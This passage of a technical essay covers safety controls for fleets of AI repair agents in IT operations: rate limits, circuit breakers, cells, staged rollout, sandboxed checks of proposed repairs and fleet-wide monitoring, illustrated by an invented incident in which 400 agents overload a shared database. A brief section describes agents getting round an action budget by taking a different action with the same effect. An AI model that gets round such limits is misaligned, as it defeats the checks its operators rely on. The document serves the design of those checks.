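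Envoy has a mechanism of this kind for individual servers. According to *Outlier detection (proto)*, Envoy stops using a server after five server errors in a row. The first removal lasts 30 seconds, the second 60, and so on up to five minutes. Envoy can add jitter so that its many copies don't all return to the server at once, but it adds none by default. By default it also removes at most 10% of the servers in a group, which limits the damage if a shared fault makes every server return errors. Envoy uses the term "circuit breaker" for a simpler mechanism, a cap on simultaneous connections and requests, set by default at 1,024 each.

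AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they give a system two modes of behaviour, which makes it harder to test, and can add considerably to recovery time. It prefers a token bucket for retries, which slows them down without stopping the first attempts.

### Breakers that stop the repairs

The circuit breakers described so far protect a service from its callers. Another kind stops repair automation when so many machines appear to have failed that the signal is suspect, or when repairs would do more harm than good.

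Kubernetes combines a rate limit with a circuit breaker. When a machine has been unreachable for five minutes, Kubernetes starts moving that machine's programs elsewhere, a step called eviction. By default, it evicts programs from at most one machine every ten seconds. Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?* explains that a token bucket enforces this rate. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone look unhealthy, Kubernetes slows to one machine every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer.

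Suppose a cluster has three zones of 200 machines each and trouble in only one of them. After the first five minutes, the default settings give these times:

| Machines that look unhealthy in the zone | Share of the zone | Time between evictions | Time to clear them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 54.5% | 10 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 110 | 55% | 100 seconds | 3 hours |
| 199 | 99.5% | 100 seconds | 5½ hours |
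| 200 | 100% | 10 seconds | 33 minutes |

If the reading is false, slowing down gives engineers time to find the fault in the monitoring, because Kubernetes would disturb only 18 of the 110 machines in half an hour. If the 110 machines are really dead, though, some programs will wait for hours. Oddly, as the last two rows show, one working machine among 200 is enough to keep Kubernetes slow, because the exception applies only to a completely unhealthy zone.

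Operators can raise these rates, but Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* warns that a high rate may overload the cluster and that evicted programs may have no other node to run on, which slows recovery.

Envoy's panic threshold suspends a different reaction, the redirecting of traffic away from servers that fail their health checks. Take the earlier ten servers that share 1,000 requests a second and can handle 130 each. With the default threshold of 50%:

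| Servers that pass their checks | Servers Envoy uses | Requests per second for each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 125 |
| 7 | 7 | 143 |
| 5 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | all 10 | 100 |

When only four of ten servers pass their health checks, Envoy ignores the checks and sends traffic to all ten. If the checks were wrong, every request succeeds. If the other six servers have in fact failed, 60% of requests fail, but each working server gets 100 requests a second, which it can handle. If Envoy sent traffic only to the four that passed, each would get 250 requests a second and probably fail too.

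With the default threshold, when only five, six or seven servers pass their health checks, Envoy still sends all traffic to those servers and overloads them. The fleet needs eight working servers at this level of traffic, so a threshold of 80% would protect it. But at night, when traffic halves, four servers are enough, and an 80% threshold would needlessly send requests to dead machines. A fixed threshold can't suit both loads, because the share of servers the fleet needs changes with traffic.

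Envoy offers two ways to avoid sending requests to failed servers. Operators can give it a backup group of servers, and Envoy then ignores the panic threshold as long as the two groups together have enough healthy servers. It counts a group as having full capacity when 72% of its servers are healthy, which overestimates what the ten servers here can handle. Operators can also have Envoy stop sending traffic to any server during a panic. Every request then fails, but the servers get a chance to recover. This suits services that tend to fail completely, but makes little sense for one that can still answer some requests.

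### Applying the limits to AI agents

A circuit breaker for AI repairs could use the same three states. It might open when more than ten services raise the same alert within a minute, or when several repairs in a row fail to clear an alert. While it was open, agents could investigate but not change anything, and the breaker would page an engineer. In the half-open state, one agent could repair one service and wait for the result. In the incident with 400 services, this breaker would have opened at 0:38, two minutes before the first restart. It would also have opened if restoring the old configuration file had been the right repair for every service, so an engineer must be able to close it by hand.

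Engineers also need to practise using such a breaker, because one that opens once a year gives them little experience with it. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends trying out recovery methods before an emergency.

Jitter is easy to apply to agents. If each of the 400 agents had waited a random time of up to ten minutes after its diagnosis, then checked its alert again before acting, about 35 would have restarted their services before the alerts cleared. That is fewer than the 51 needed to keep the database overloaded. The software around the agent should pick the delay, since agents on the same model might tend to pick similar ones.

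Counting an agent's actions is harder than counting retries of a web request. Each retry uses about the same amount of resources, but an agent can choose between restarting a server, failing over a database and deleting a whole environment. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) lists what a provider needs in order to set a limit, starting with a way to map each request to the service it uses. Even for ordinary requests, Google found that the number of queries was often a poor guide to load, because queries use different amounts of resources and those amounts change over time. It usually measures processor time instead.

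A budget for agents could deduct different numbers of tokens for different actions, as AWS does for different kinds of retry. A restart might use one token for a service with no cache and ten for one that sends all its requests to the database until its cache refills. The right number would also depend on the time of day, since the same restart does less harm when the database is quiet. A permanent deletion should require a person's approval however many tokens are left.

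Agents can also get around a limit without meaning to. An agent that has no tokens for a restart may undo the latest software release, which also restarts the service. A limit on the restart command alone would not prevent this, so the budget should count an action's effects, such as how many servers it takes out of service. Similarly, a retry limit should count every repair made in response to an alert, not just identical requests, because an agent may try five different repairs.

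These checks have to run outside the agent, in the software that carries out its actions, because the agent may misread or override an instruction in a prompt. But an agent can make better use of a refusal than a script can. If the refusal shows that 390 other services have also asked to restart, the agent has good evidence that the fault is not in its own service.

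## Limiting how far one failure or action can spread

A rate limit slows harmful actions, but those that get through can still affect every user. Engineers therefore also try to reduce the blast radius, which is the share of users, machines or data that one fault or action can affect. They divide the system in advance so that a problem in one part does not spread to the others.

A 2011 AWS storage outage, in which trouble in one zone overloaded a control plane that served the whole region, inspired one such design. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, which AWS built to track where each volume's copies are. It gives every volume its own tiny database, which runs on seven machines and needs four of them to work. Each machine takes part in many of these databases, and AWS tries to give each machine a different mix. If a faulty update crashes all seven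 machines behind one volume, the other databases should each lose only a few machines and keep working.

### Cells

A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a share of the users. A simple program called a cell router sends each request to the right cell, for example by customer number. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) gives the example of a service with ten cells, where losing one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

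Cells have a fixed maximum size, so engineers can load a test cell until it breaks, which is rarely practical for a whole service. But small cells need more spare capacity, because fewer servers share the load of one that fails. If one server in a cell of three fails, each of the other two must carry 50% more load.

AWS suggests that operators ask whether they would rather have 5% of requests fail for all customers or every request fail for 5% of customers. Cells produce the second result. It isn't always better, because a customer who can retry may hardly notice a 5% failure rate, while a customer in a failed cell has to wait for it to recover.

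### Shuffle sharding

A single customer's flood of traffic, or a request that crashes any server that handles it, can take down one server after another as the load balancer redirects it. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how to contain this damage in a service with eight workers. If engineers divide the workers into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to one pair, the harmful customer takes down only its own pair, which affects a quarter of all customers.

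In shuffle sharding, each customer gets a different small set of workers, and the sets overlap. Eight workers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If customers are spread evenly over these pairs and one customer's pair fails, the effect is:

| Workers shared with the harmful customer | Pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 3.6% | no service |
| one | 12 | 42.9% | one worker left |
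| none | 15 | 53.6% | both workers still available |

Only one customer in 28 loses service completely, but this depends on retries. Without them, customers with one worker left lose half their requests, and total losses come to 1/28 + ½ × 12/28, or 25% of requests, the same as with fixed pairs. With retries, those customers move all their traffic to their remaining worker, and each of the six surviving workers carries 29% more load, whereas with fixed pairs the survivors would carry no extra load. The workers can absorb the increase only if they normally run below about 78% of capacity.

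The advantage also disappears when workers fail at random. Under shuffle sharding, 3.6% of customers lose service when any two workers fail. With fixed pairs, two failed workers have a one-in-seven chance of belonging to the same pair, in which case a quarter of customers lose service, so the average is also 3.6%.

The method isolates customers much better as the number of servers grows. Route 53, the DNS service of AWS, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so if an attack on one domain disables all four of its servers, every other domain still has at least two working.

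### Staged rollout

Cells don't help if an engineer installs the same faulty update in all of them at once. A staged rollout changes a few places first and waits for signs of trouble before it continues. AWS (2021) describes a typical schedule:

| Stage | What changes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | usually at most 10% of requests in a region or zone | 1 hour |
| First wave | one quiet region, one zone or cell at a time | 12 hours |
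| Second wave | one busy region, one zone or cell at a time | 2–4 hours |
| Later waves | several regions at once, but one zone or cell in each | 2–4 hours |

Each wave starts on one machine. The rollout takes four or five working days, and if a serious alarm fires at any point, the system automatically restores the previous version.

A rollout stage reveals only the faults that occur during it. AWS may require at least 100 requests before a rollout continues. If an update breaks one request in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 100 requests will fail is only about 10%. A defect that needs an unusual combination of conditions, as Microsoft's did in November 2026, can pass every stage.

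AWS also blocks new rollouts while a serious alarm is active, because a change could make the problem worse. Repair agents, by contrast, make changes in response to alarms, so they act when the system has the least room for mistakes. AWS developers can override the block if recovery requires a change, but changes during an incident are treated as exceptions that someone has to justify.

### Static stability

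A system has static stability if it keeps running when something it depends on fails, without needing the control plane to act. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* gives the example of the physical servers that run customers' machines. Each server stores the network information it needs, so if the control plane fails, the server may miss updates but existing traffic continues.

For a service spread over several zones, static stability means having enough servers in advance to survive the loss of one zone. The spare capacity needed is

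extra capacity = 1 ÷ (number of zones − 1)

To carry its full load after losing one zone, a service needs 100% extra capacity if it runs in two zones, 50% in three and 33% in four. Several of AWS's own services run in three zones with 50% extra capacity, so each zone normally carries about two thirds of the load it has handled in tests.

Keeping fewer servers and launching more when a zone fails costs less. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that this approach works less well in a large failure, because it needs both a working control plane and free machines elsewhere. In October 2025, some of the machines behind AWS's Lambda service were terminated, and the service could not reliably replace them.

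Partial faults that health checks miss can spread between zones through ordinary requests. Suppose one of three zones has such a fault, and a request passes through five services, each equally likely to run in any zone. The request avoids the bad zone only 13% of the time, or (2/3)⁵. If it stays in the zone where it started, it avoids the fault 67% of the time, so AWS keeps traffic for some of its most basic services inside one zone.

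Static stability also makes it safer to switch off repair automation. AWS's *Static stability* argues that the most reliable recovery methods need the fewest changes. If a service can survive losing a zone without repairs, an operator can stop every agent during a confusing incident and lose little by waiting.

### Confining agents to cells

Repair agents can defeat all of these designs if they can act everywhere. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* warns that any tool able to act on many servers at once can make them fail together. Amazon's patching system reduces this risk by limiting its speed and never working on more than one zone at a time. Tools for services that are divided into cells avoid acting on several cells at once.

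The same rule could apply to AI agents, each with credentials that work in only one cell, so that a mistaken command could not reach the others. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written contract for each level of autonomy, listing the tools an agent may use, the independent checks on its actions, its action budget, and its duties to introduce changes in stages and undo them. The paper's survey of 185 sources found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that carry out changes.

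Suppose the 400 services in the invented incident do not depend on one another, and the company splits them into ten cells of 40. Each cell has its own database, which normally receives 2,000 queries a second and can answer 3,000. If a backup slows one database, only that cell's 40 agents receive an alert, and at most a tenth of the services are overloaded.

But a smaller database also has less spare capacity. Each restart still adds 200 queries a second, so six restarts can overload a cell, compared with 51 for the shared database. If each agent wrongly restarts its service 5% of the time, independently of the others, the shared database is practically never overloaded, whereas a cell is overloaded on about one alert in 72. If all the agents make the same mistake, the shared database fails completely, while cells limit the damage. Cells therefore help most against correlated mistakes. The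 company would still want to limit each cell to five restarts at a time.

Separate credentials also do not prevent agents in different cells from acting at the same time. If all ten backups start at midnight, agents in all ten cells receive the same alert and may all order restarts, each within its own permissions. The company could stagger the backups. It could also require agents to finish and check repairs in one cell before repairs in the next begin, though this would slow recovery when every cell needs the repair.

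Operators should also roll out agent updates in stages, because a new model version, prompt or runbook can change the decisions of every agent that uses it. They should introduce each update in one cell first and keep the old version running elsewhere. A company that uses a model hosted by another firm has to pin the version, or the provider may change it in every region at once.

Waiting 12 hours between stages would reveal little about an agent, though, because serious alerts are rare. If a cell has one such alert a month, there is less than a 2% chance that it happens during the wait. Operators would learn more by replaying past incidents to the new version, or by having it propose repairs for a few weeks without carrying them out.

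Permissions can also favour actions that an agent can undo. An agent might be allowed to restore an old setting on its own but need approval to delete anything. But a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it, especially if many agents take it at the same time.

### What a mix of models buys

Running different models in different places might keep one model's mistake from affecting the whole fleet, but it helps less when the models share errors, which they often do. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.1 gave a standard deviation of 69 around an average of 50 repairs. If the operator splits the agents equally among four models whose actions are uncorrelated with one another, the standard deviation falls to 35. If agents on different models still have a correlation of 0.06, it falls only to 58.

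Using only one model in each cell also limits how many cells a model's mistake can reach. If each of the ten cells has 40 agents, ten on each of four models, a mistake by one model could cause ten restarts in every cell, and six are enough to overload a cell. If each cell uses only one model, the same mistake reaches two or three cells.

Using a mix of models has drawbacks. The operator has to test four models instead of one and maintain instructions for each, and some cells get a model that isn't the best available. If the best model misjudges 5% of alerts and the other three misjudge 10%, the fleet's average error rate rises from 5% to 8.75%. The operator accepts more mistakes in return for fewer that affect everyone. Incidents may also become harder to understand, just as AWS found that random differences between servers made bugs harder to reproduce.

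### Trying a repair in a sandbox

An operator can predict what an action will affect before allowing it, instead of limiting what an agent can reach. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which treats a repair proposed by a language model as untrusted code. The model can choose only from five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining it (taking traffic off it), shifting traffic, limiting requests and restoring an old configuration.

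GuardedAct tries each proposal in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It simulates the next 60 seconds and checks services up to three steps away from the target. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The predicted reach is the sum, over these services, of

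traffic weight × share of the simulated time spent degraded

GuardedAct then combines this with a score for how easily the action can be undone, from 0.90 for restoring a configuration to 0.10 for a restart:

confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach among the proposals) × (1 − reversibility)

The system carries out a repair automatically if the confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person. The formula compares each proposal with the worst one, so a restart passes if its reach is less than about 44% of the largest reach among the proposals. The same restart would fail if it were the only proposal. A dangerous repair can therefore pass because the model also proposed something much worse.

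Cai and colleagues tested the system on DeathStarBench, an imitation social network, with 30 running programs. They caused five kinds of fault 100 times each.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | 0% |
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | 0% |
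| Language model with five permitted actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

Restricting the model to five kinds of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm, and it is much simpler than building a sandbox. GuardedAct's recovery rate is harder to interpret, because it sent 35% of actions to a person and the paper doesn't explain how those cases were resolved. It is also puzzling that lowering the confidence threshold to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94%, while removing the threshold cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points.

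### Deciding whether to act at all

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) was published in July, two months before GuardedAct. It starts from the observation that a wrong repair is often worse than no repair. The system it describes can carry out a repair, pass the case to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. It learns from past incidents to resolve as many as possible while keeping false repairs, those that fail or make matters worse, within a limit set by the operator.

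Before acting, the system checks three risks separately: how far the action's effects may spread, how hard it is to undo, and how uncertain the outcome is. It measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of five models differ. If any of the three risks exceeds its limit, the system rejects the action. In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service, and the runbook's recommended fix was a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart as too hard to undo and drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

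Dai and colleagues tested their system on Train Ticket, an imitation booking system with 41 services, using 11 kinds of fault. It resolved 78.6% of incidents, with false repairs in 11.2%. A runbook resolved 76.1% with 18.3% false repairs, and a language model without risk checks resolved 72.4% with 21.4%. The comparison favors the new system because it passed 36.5% of decisions to people, whose successes counted toward its results, while the other two passed none. When the researchers adjusted several learned methods to pass about 34% of decisions to people, the new system still had the lowest rate of false repairs, 11.4% against 13.8% for the next best.

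False repairs could exceed the budget, reaching 11.2% with a target of 10% and 7.8% with a target of 5%.

The system also refers fewer decisions to engineers when they are busy. At a high workload, it referred 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This saves engineers' attention on an ordinary busy day, but they are busiest when one fault has set off hundreds of alerts, which is when agents should be least likely to act alone.

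Neither system accounts for other agents acting at the same moment. GuardedAct simulates one action at a time, and Dai and colleagues ran each action alone in a copy of the system that they reset afterwards. In the invented incident with a shared database, a sandbox would predict that one restart adds 1% to the database's load. If 400 agents each tested a restart in their own sandbox, every prediction could be correct and all 400 restarts could still be approved.

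Dai and colleagues give clearing a cache as an example of a safe action, with a reach of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. Those scores may be fair for one service, but clearing the caches of 51 services was enough to keep the invented database overloaded. A sandbox could cover this case by simulating the repair in every service that has raised the same alert. It could also include repairs already in progress, if software such as CloudWeaver kept track of them.

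### When boundaries fail

Redundant parts can share something that nobody counted. Brooker gives a formula for a system with N machines in one data centre. If each machine works a fraction A of the time and the data centre a fraction D, then

availability = D × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ)

If three machines each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together one millionth of the time. But if they share a data centre that works 99.9% of the time, the system is down about a thousand times as often, and adding more machines there barely helps.

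In a system with cells, the router is such a shared part. AWS calls it a single point of failure and recommends keeping it as simple as possible and dividing it into cells too. Agents in separate cells may also share a model provider, an action budget or a log of past incidents. GuardedAct can miss a shared part because it relies on its map of dependencies being complete.

Automation can also carry a failure across a boundary, as when load moved between Microsoft's regions in the November outage. AWS stresses that it did not design cells for failover. If ten cells run at 70% of capacity and one loses power, moving its users to the other nine raises their load to 78%, which is probably safe. But if a customer's traffic broke the cell, moving its users sends that traffic to healthy cells and may break them too. An agent with permission to move users between cells has to tell these cases apart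 with incomplete evidence, so there is a good argument for leaving that decision to a person, even though the failed cell's users then wait longer.

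## Monitoring for collective behaviour

An engineer deciding whether to stop a fleet of agents needs to see what the agents are doing together, which separate logs for each agent don't show. In the hypothetical incident with 400 services and one database, the harm came from the combined effect of 400 restarts. Each log would contain a plausible investigation and one restart, and a reviewer who read only that log would probably approve.

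*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that many individually reasonable actions cause in combination. Investigators cannot trace such harm to one faulty step and can only attribute it to the agents as a group.

Dividing monitoring among teams can also hide the agents' combined behaviour. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15, each monitored by a separate team. In the first week, the agents in one group resolve 84% of requests without help and pass on the rest. This is within the usual range, so the group's team reports normal operations, but it cannot see the other groups.

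### What to record

To reconstruct the total, an operator needs the same few items from every agent.

| Item | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | whether ten agents acted once or one agent acted ten times |
| Model, prompt and runbook versions | what the agents that acted have in common |
| Triggering signal | which actions respond to the same alert |
| Target and its dependencies | how many actions affect one resource |
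| Action, including "none" | what share of the agents chose the same response |
| Time of alert, decision and action | whether the actions came in a burst |

Reid and colleagues want identities that distinguish individual copies of an agent, since copies share a model and a name. Decisions to do nothing are easy to leave out of the records, but the other figures are hard to interpret without them. If 60 agents restart their services, that could be every agent that received the alert or 6% of a thousand.

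*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reporting agent incidents. A clock error of two seconds barely affects a count per minute, but it can reverse the apparent order of two actions, which matters when investigators want to know whether one agent copied another.

Operators also have to keep the records long enough. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but doesn't specify fields for recording an agent's tool calls or the work it delegates. At one serious alert a month, six months of logs would cover only six alerts.

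### Counting actions

The simplest measure is the number of actions per minute across the fleet. If each of the 400 services normally restarts once a month, independently of the others, three or more will restart in the same minute about once in 14 years. An alarm set at three would therefore hardly ever go off by chance, though it would have to exclude planned releases.

An alarm triggered by the third restart might still come too late. If the 400 agents space their restarts evenly over one minute, the third comes after half a second. Fifty-one restarts are enough to keep the database overloaded, and the 51st comes about seven seconds after the third. That is enough time for software to stop the remaining restarts, but not for a person. The 400 matching alerts arrive two minutes before the first restart, so counting alerts and proposed repairs as well as completed ones gives an operator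 far more time.

A second measure is the ratio of the variance to the mean in the number of agents acting per alert. Dividing the earlier variance formula by the mean gives

variance ÷ mean = (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

where N is the number of agents, p the probability that each acts, and r the correlation between any two. With p at 5%, the ratios are:

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
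|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 | 96 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 95 | 950 |

This measure is sensitive in a large fleet. If 1,000 agents act independently, the ratio calculated from ten alerts exceeds 1.8 only about 5% of the time. If the correlation between pairs of agents is 0.01, the ratio averages about 10, so ten alerts are usually enough to detect a correlation too weak to notice in a single pair. In a pilot with ten agents, the same correlation raises the ratio only from 0.95 to 1.04, which is far too little to detect.

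Ten alerts are too few to show how bad the worst surge could be. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, more than 300 agents act on 1.3% of alerts, so there is an 88% chance that ten alerts include no such surge.

A high ratio can also come from mixing different kinds of alert. Suppose each agent acts independently, with a probability of 9% on a disk alert and 1% on a network alert, and the two kinds are equally common. The ratio is below 1 for each kind but about 33 for both together. The control plane has to handle the combined variation, whatever its cause. But an engineer who wants to know whether the agents share a mistake should calculate the ratio separately for each kind of alert.

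### Comparing choices and effects

After a single alert, an operator can calculate the share of agents that chose the most common action. Entropy, a measure of how evenly choices are spread, uses the whole distribution. It is 0 if every agent chooses the same action and 2 bits if the agents divide equally among four actions. If 80% restart, 10% undo a release, 5% add capacity and 5% page a person, entropy is about 1 bit.

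Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest checking for a model monoculture by measuring entropy, similarity between responses and rates of disagreement. They warn that agents can express the same idea in different words, which makes a fleet look more diverse than it is. When agents carry out repairs, operators can largely avoid this problem by comparing actions and targets instead of written explanations.

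The remaining measures concern effects: how many agents act on one resource, and how much of the attempted work succeeds. In the invented incident, the figures would be:

| Measure | 1:00, agents investigating | Just after 2:38, services restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Services with the same alert | 400 | 400 |
| Restarts in the past minute | 0 | 400 |
| Share of agents choosing a restart | no choices yet | 100% |
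| Most agents acting on any one service | 0 | 1 |
| Agents whose actions add load to the database | 0 | 400 |
| Queries answered in time, as a share of those sent | 95% | close to 0 |

The operator has to follow the dependencies to the database, because counting the agents that act on each service would not reveal the problem. Comparing goodput with attempted work exposes the overload. In the MongoDB experiment described earlier, only about 3% of attempts succeeded during the overload. The database's processor use would be misleading, because it stays high during the overload.

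### Measuring timing

Some automated agents act on a cycle, such as running a check every five minutes, and their synchrony depends on when in the cycle each one acts. Physicists measure this by placing each agent as a point on a clock face and averaging the points' positions. The distance of the average from the centre, divided by the radius, is 1 if all the agents act at the same moment and close to 0 if they are spread evenly around the cycle.

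*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses this measure on groups of 17 agents. Each agent read the others' relative positions on a circle and chose to move forward, stay or move back, with no instruction to synchronise. GPT-5.4 mini agents aligned in all 12 runs when they received a short numerical summary of the positions, but in none when they received a histogram. Claude agents using the larger of two step sizes did the opposite, aligning in every run with the histograms and in none with the summary.

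The summary left out some detail, so the group results reflect a difference in information as well as format. But in a separate test on fixed positions, agents also chose differently when two histograms showed the same information with different labels. Redesigning a dashboard may therefore change how closely the agents act together. Operators should record the format and repeat the measurements after a redesign. The agents on the circle had no task to complete, so the size of the effect in incident repair is unknown.

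In the experiment, some groups split into two clusters on opposite sides of the circle, which gave the measure a value near 0 even though the agents were far from evenly spread. If half a fleet acts at the start of each five-minute cycle and half in the middle, the measure is exactly 0, but the control plane still receives two large bursts. Doubling every angle before averaging brings the two clusters together, so the measure can detect them.

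### Harmful and useful bursts

Agents also act together when their services share a real fault. If a faulty configuration file crashes all 400 services and every agent restores the old file, the number of actions per minute and the share of agents choosing the same repair are as high as in the database incident, even though the repair is correct. Operators therefore need to measure both how closely the agents act together and whether their repairs work.

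To test a repair, the operator can let a few agents, say five, act first and compare their services with the ones still waiting. With the faulty file, the five repaired services recover and the other 395 stay down. With the slow database, all 400 remain slow until the backup ends, and the five restarts raise the load by 5%. Comparing services before and after the repair is not enough, because if the five agents restart their services just before the database recovers on its own, the restarts appear to have helped. The operator also has to watch the total load, because a repair that harms a shared database can make both the repaired and the waiting services worse and leave no difference between them.

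Even a good check may produce many false alarms. Suppose a fleet has 20 synchronised bursts a year, of which 18 are useful responses to a real common fault and two are harmful. An alarm based on synchrony alone is false nine times in ten. If a check on results correctly classifies 90% of each kind, it flags about two useful bursts and two harmful ones a year, so half its alarms are still false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the agents for a minute, but not if it keeps 400 crashed services down for an hour.

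### Testing many agents together

Replaying a recorded incident to separate copies of an agent shows how often they choose the same first repair, but not what happens next, because the recording does not change when the agents act. Ezaki and colleagues make the same point about their own replays of fixed positions. Engineers need a simulation to test the feedback, one in which 400 restarts empty 400 caches and slow the database.

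Reid and colleagues (2025) call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment. They recommend including the agents' real prompts and tools, the channels between agents and the safeguards around them. Engineers can cause failures on purpose, reword the prompts slightly, and add agents until the behaviour changes. The number of agents matters a great deal. If only 40 of the 400 services had agents during a pilot, 40 simultaneous restarts would add only 8,000 queries a second, within the database's spare capacity of 10,000, and the pilot would appear safe.

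Small tests may also mislead if agents react to one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measures how an agent's decision to share a post depends on how many contacts it has and how many of them have already shared it. The results of a test with 20 repair agents may hold for 400 if the agents respond to the fraction of neighbours that have restarted, but they won't if the agents respond to the number, because ten restarts are half of the test group but could easily happen in a fleet of 400.

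Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many simulation runs. If 300 simulated incidents produce no cascade, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and the real system. With a factor of five, a 2% rate becomes 10%. However, the choice of factor is a judgement, and the adjustment has no effect when the simulated rate is zero.

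The 2026 analysis recommends fault injection, in which testers delay replies, corrupt results or make tools contradict one another. They then measure whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For operations agents, a useful test would delay the load figures by two minutes while the database is slow.

Human oversight also needs testing. Reid and colleagues (2026) propose slipping known mistakes and replays of near misses into the stream of actions that people review. Testers would compare how many mistakes reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when given plenty of time. They also recommend giving reviewers the authority to force manual operation, and leaving some decisions to people so that they keep their skills.

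A single drill in which engineers switch off the automation would show how long they take to find the switch, whether the agents' helpers also stop, and whether other software turns the agents back on, as Puppet did with Reddit's autoscaler. In October 2025, AWS took almost two and three-quarter hours to switch off automatic failover after detecting the load balancer problem. A drill could also show whether the service can run that long without repairs.

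### How far the proposed controls have been tested

The two analyses by Reid and colleagues are more useful as lists of methods to try than as evidence that those methods work. The 2025 analysis covers how to identify and measure risks inside one organisation. It describes the field as immature, with little data on real failures.

In their 2026 analysis, Reid and colleagues add controls, including some for what they call destabilising dynamics, in which many agents respond to the same signal and disrupt the environment they share. They propose compulsory delays between a decision and its effect, and monitoring of the whole population with circuit breakers that respond in stages. They say these controls could work in principle, and they leave the choice to each organisation. Stock markets already use circuit breakers, but the analysis reports no trial of this combination on a fleet of operations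 agents. One possible reason, suggested by their industry consultations, is that companies have many agents but rarely design them to work together.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the chance that an irreversible disaster eventually happens is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run, so better detectors would not reduce it. They conclude that operators have to prevent irreversible actions in advance and depend less on any one model. This result assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action. An approval step that holds a deletion until someone has checked it would break that assumption, but an alarm that goes off after the deletion would not. The argument is therefore strong for deletions but applies much less to restarts, where stopping after the first 50 could prevent most of the harm.

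### When the agents belong to different companies

Suppose 100 companies each run ten agents on the same cloud provider, and every pair of the 1,000 agents has a correlation of 0.1. Each company finds a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.8 in its own logs, which is hard to distinguish from chance without many alerts. The provider, which receives requests from all the agents, finds a ratio of 96.

The provider can count these requests, but usually cannot tell whether an agent or a person ordered them, or which alert prompted them. Each company has that information only for its own agents. A model provider may receive similar questions from many companies at once without knowing which repairs followed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) concludes that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so several must monitor together to detect it.

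As a modest solution, each agent could attach its identity and a general alert code to every repair request. The cloud provider could then detect, without reading anyone's logs, that 600 agents at 80 companies were responding to slow storage. Reid and colleagues (2026) propose a shared system of identities and records that each participant signs cryptographically. A signature makes it hard for a company to disown a record later, but does not prove that the record is accurate.

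Companies may hesitate to reveal their faults to a supplier or a competitor, but there is some precedent for sharing less than the full data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Companies would have to share operational information much faster, because a surge of repairs can do damage within a minute.

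Someone would also need the authority to act. A cloud provider can limit requests to its own control plane, but it cannot stop agents from moving the same work to another provider. Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation can halt a failure that crosses several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it caused an interruption by intervening.

### Incident reports and missing evidence

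Incident reports are too slow to stop a surge, but they could show which warning signs came before it. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's permissions, memory, tools and versions, its connections to other agents, and a trace of its steps. They wrote it for security incidents but suggest that the description of the agent could also be used in reports on other failures.

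A report on a correlated response would also need to state how many agents received the signal, how many acted, when they acted, what load their actions added, and what stopped them. It should include near misses too, such as a burst of restarts that the database survived. The experts warned that detailed reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

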